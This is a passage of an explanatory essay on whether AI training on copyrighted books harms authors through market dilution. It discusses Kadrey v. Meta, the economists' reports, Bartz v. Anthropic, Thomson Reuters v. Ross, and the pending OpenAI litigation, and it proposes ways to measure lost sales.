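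A researcher could measure this with a small change to the study of one illustrator's clients. In that study, clients chose AI for 80 articles, and would have commissioned the illustrator for 16 of them if AI had been unavailable. The researcher could replace the AI picture with one from a generator trained without copyrighted pictures, instead of removing it. If clients still used AI for 60 of the articles and hired the illustrator for 5 of the other 20, then training on copyrighted pictures would explain 5 of the 16 lost commissions. This generator serves the same purpose as the other photographers' portraits of Prince in Sprigman's analysis.

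The two generators would need the same design and computing power, so that only the training data differed. That could be expensive, and the researcher would have to decide whether to replace the missing pictures. Chhabria noted that models improve with more text, so a model trained without copyrighted data could be weaker partly because it had less data, rather than because it lacked copyrighted data in particular.

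The opinion is also unclear about which works to remove from the training data. In one place the court considers models trained without copyrighted books, and in another a world where developers can't copy the plaintiffs' books. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books, and leaving those out would presumably have made very little difference to Llama. If courts removed only the books in the lawsuit, almost no author could prove dilution, even if authors as a whole had lost a large part of their income. The rule that courts must consider what would happen if everyone copied is a good reason to remove all the copyrighted books.

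The 500 lost sales measure the harm from unlicensed copying only if the company would otherwise have left the books out of its training data. Chhabria predicted instead that AI companies would find a way to pay for permission if the law required it. A model trained on licensed books would be just as good at writing romances, so the novelist would still sell 8,000 books but would also receive a fee. The novelist's loss from unlicensed copying would then be the fee, which Chhabria refused to count.

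### What the two economists showed

*Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber* (Spulber, 2025), by the authors' economist, defined substitutes in the usual way, by how demand for one product responds to the price of the other. Spulber reasoned that the arrival of AI books works like a price cut on a substitute and reduces demand for human-written books. This argument is sound on the direction of the effect but does not show how large it is.

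The excerpt of the report filed in court relies heavily on press accounts for evidence that this was happening. In one, three weeks before a book by the software writer Chris Cowell was due out, Cowell found what seemed to be an AI-generated book on Amazon with the same title and subject. Many of the other examples are also imitations that copy a title or use a real author's name. Such books may well take sales, but they do it by deceiving buyers, and the law has other remedies for that. They are weak evidence about readers who knowingly buy an original AI-generated romance novel. Spulber also wrote that the problem was competition from works "that infringe on authors' copyrighted works", whereas dilution is about works that don't infringe.

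Spulber also pointed to Chegg, which sells homework help. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was 7% lower than a year earlier, and its chief executive had blamed ChatGPT for slowing growth. Students who want an answer to a chemistry problem may switch to a chatbot much more readily than people who want a novel. The fall in revenue also reflects the whole effect of ChatGPT, including whatever it could have done without copyrighted training data.

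Spulber argues that if readers can't tell good books from poor AI ones before buying, they may become unwilling to pay much for any unfamiliar book, and good writers may give up. Economists call this a market for lemons, after a paper about used cars. The argument could have led to a useful test. If this is happening, unknown authors should be losing more sales than established ones, whose names are a sign of quality, and a researcher could check this with ordinary sales data.

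Meta's economist, Sinkinson, did use sales data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Sinkinson found that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect, at least shortly afterwards, on sales of the plaintiffs' books or of other books in Llama's training data. The plaintiffs had no figures to counter this finding, so it was enough for Meta to win on the fourth fair use factor.

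But even a substantial loss could have escaped notice in the plaintiffs' sales. Suppose an author's sales over six months typically move up or down by 40% relative to similar books, for reasons such as a prize or a film. For an average over 13 authors, the margin of error is

1.96 × 40 ÷ √13 ≈ 22 percentage points

An average loss of 20% could then be due to chance. With 1,300 books, the margin of error would shrink to about 2 percentage points, so the result for the other books in the training data may be more informative.

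However, a larger sample doesn't help if the comparison group is wrong. The opinion doesn't specify what Sinkinson compared the sales with. If the comparison group was books outside the training data, the analysis could have missed dilution, because a generated gardening guide competes with all other gardening guides, including those Meta didn't copy. If AI had cut both groups' sales by 10%, the comparison would have shown no effect.

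The release date is also a problem. By April 2024, people had been using ChatGPT for over a year, and Meta had already released two versions of Llama. Suppose an author would have been selling 10,000 books without language models, but was selling 9,200 before Llama 3 and 9,150 after it. The release would appear to have reduced sales by about 0.5%, although language models had reduced them by 8.5% in total. It also takes time to generate, edit and publish a book, and more time for readers to find it.

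The finding is still some evidence in Meta's favour. If AI had taken half of the plaintiffs' sales by 2024, they would have seen the loss in their royalty statements and could have told the court. Chhabria was right that a weak study was better than none, but the result provides little evidence about lesser-known authors or the years since.

### Harm or lawful competition

Two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, William Alsup, another judge in the same court, rejected the dilution argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that he held Anthropic's use of books for training to be fair, but not its building of a library of pirated copies. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also lead to competing books. He said this isn't the "competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act". Anthropic later agreed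 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies, so the settlement isn't evidence of how many sales AI books displace.

Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because one person with a language model can produce far more books than a class of former pupils. That is a good reason to expect more harm, but it doesn't settle whether this kind of harm should count.

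The US Copyright Office took a position close to Chhabria's in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It said that the fourth factor covers any effect on the market, and that thousands of AI romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used for training. It acknowledged that the question was new for the courts. Unlike Chhabria, the Office would also count lost licence fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Judges may follow the report if they find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

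Critics reply that dilution would give authors a right they have never had, since copyright doesn't protect a genre or a style. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as arguing that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, couldn't block competing romances that copy nothing from them. Kang's own organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a rule made for AI would be applied beyond AI.

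Meta made a similar argument using two older cases in which video game companies copied a console's code to learn how it worked, then released products that competed with the console maker's. The courts allowed the copying. Chhabria answered that those products didn't benefit from the creative expression in the code, while a language model writes better because of the creative expression in the books it learned from.

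This reply is stronger than it may seem, because the dispute in these cases is about whether a company may copy existing romances to build a tool that writes competing ones. Nobody disputes that people can write competing romances themselves, and someone who writes one from scratch hasn't copied anything and needs no defence. The comparison with a model trained without copyrighted books also removes most ordinary competition from the calculation. In the novelist's example, it excludes 1,500 of the 2,000 lost sales.

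However, some of the remaining 500 may come from things that copyright doesn't protect. Suppose the model learned from copyrighted books that readers like rivals who fall in love, and readers buy its novels for that reason. Anyone may use that plot, so Sprigman's filter would give those sales little weight. Chhabria's comparison would include them, because the model wouldn't have learned the plot as well without the copying. A court applying both would need to know why readers chose the generated books, as well as how many they bought.

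Another objection, made in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), is that dilution is a speculative harm to authors collectively and fits poorly with a law of individual rights. The same problem arises in deciding which books to remove from the training data. A romance novelist may have lost 500 sales because the company copied books, but hardly any because it copied that novelist's own books. Sag accepts that some indirect substitution could count in appropriate circumstances, so the disagreement is partly about where to draw the line.

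### Where the law stood in late 2026

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use had an easier substitution question. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, to develop its own legal search tool. According to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* emphasises that Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw. It is clear without a demand model that a lawyer might subscribe to one service instead of the other.

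Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of rights holders that the ruling is bad news for companies like OpenAI. The ruling does show that using material to train AI isn't automatically fair use. But it is of limited help to an author who claims dilution, because Ross wanted the headnotes for a product with much the same purpose as Westlaw, whereas Llama does many things that a novel doesn't.

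In January 2023, a group of illustrators sued the makers of several image generators in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. In August 2024 the judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed, without deciding on fair use. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. They mainly claim that the generator reproduces protected work, which is easier to prove than dilution because the studios can put the pictures side by side. An illustrator with a recognisable style but no famous characters would find reproduction harder to prove, since copyright doesn't protect style alone.

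The case most likely to produce a ruling on dilution is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. The request was still pending in late November. Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts. By Kang's count, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. At least 44 discussed market dilution. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the US government and Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management, each filed in support of fair use.

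The news publishers may have a better chance of showing substitution than the novelists in *Kadrey* did, since Chhabria thought news was especially exposed. Rijo reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. US law lets owners who registered their works in time claim at least $750 per work in most cases, without proving lost sales. If each work qualified separately, the minimum would be about $8.1 billion. An estimate of lost sales could therefore help decide whether OpenAI owes anything, even if it did not affect the amount.

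The authors in the New York case had also planned to use a study designed to measure dilution. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) looks for AI-written text throughout each book, not just in the preview, and estimates how the AI titles affect the books around them. One of the researchers, Tuhin Chakrabarty, also led the blind comparisons of AI and human writing and is an expert witness for the authors. OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that the authors' lawyers had funded the study, but the authors and the researchers denied this under oath.

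On 2 October 2026 the authors said they would no longer rely on the study. Four days later, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), Judge Stein barred them from citing it and struck out a related report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. The order was unopposed and didn't address the study's quality, the funding dispute or any other evidence of market harm. Even if Stein had allowed the study, the authors would have needed to show how many of the lost sales they would have kept if OpenAI had trained its models without copyrighted books.
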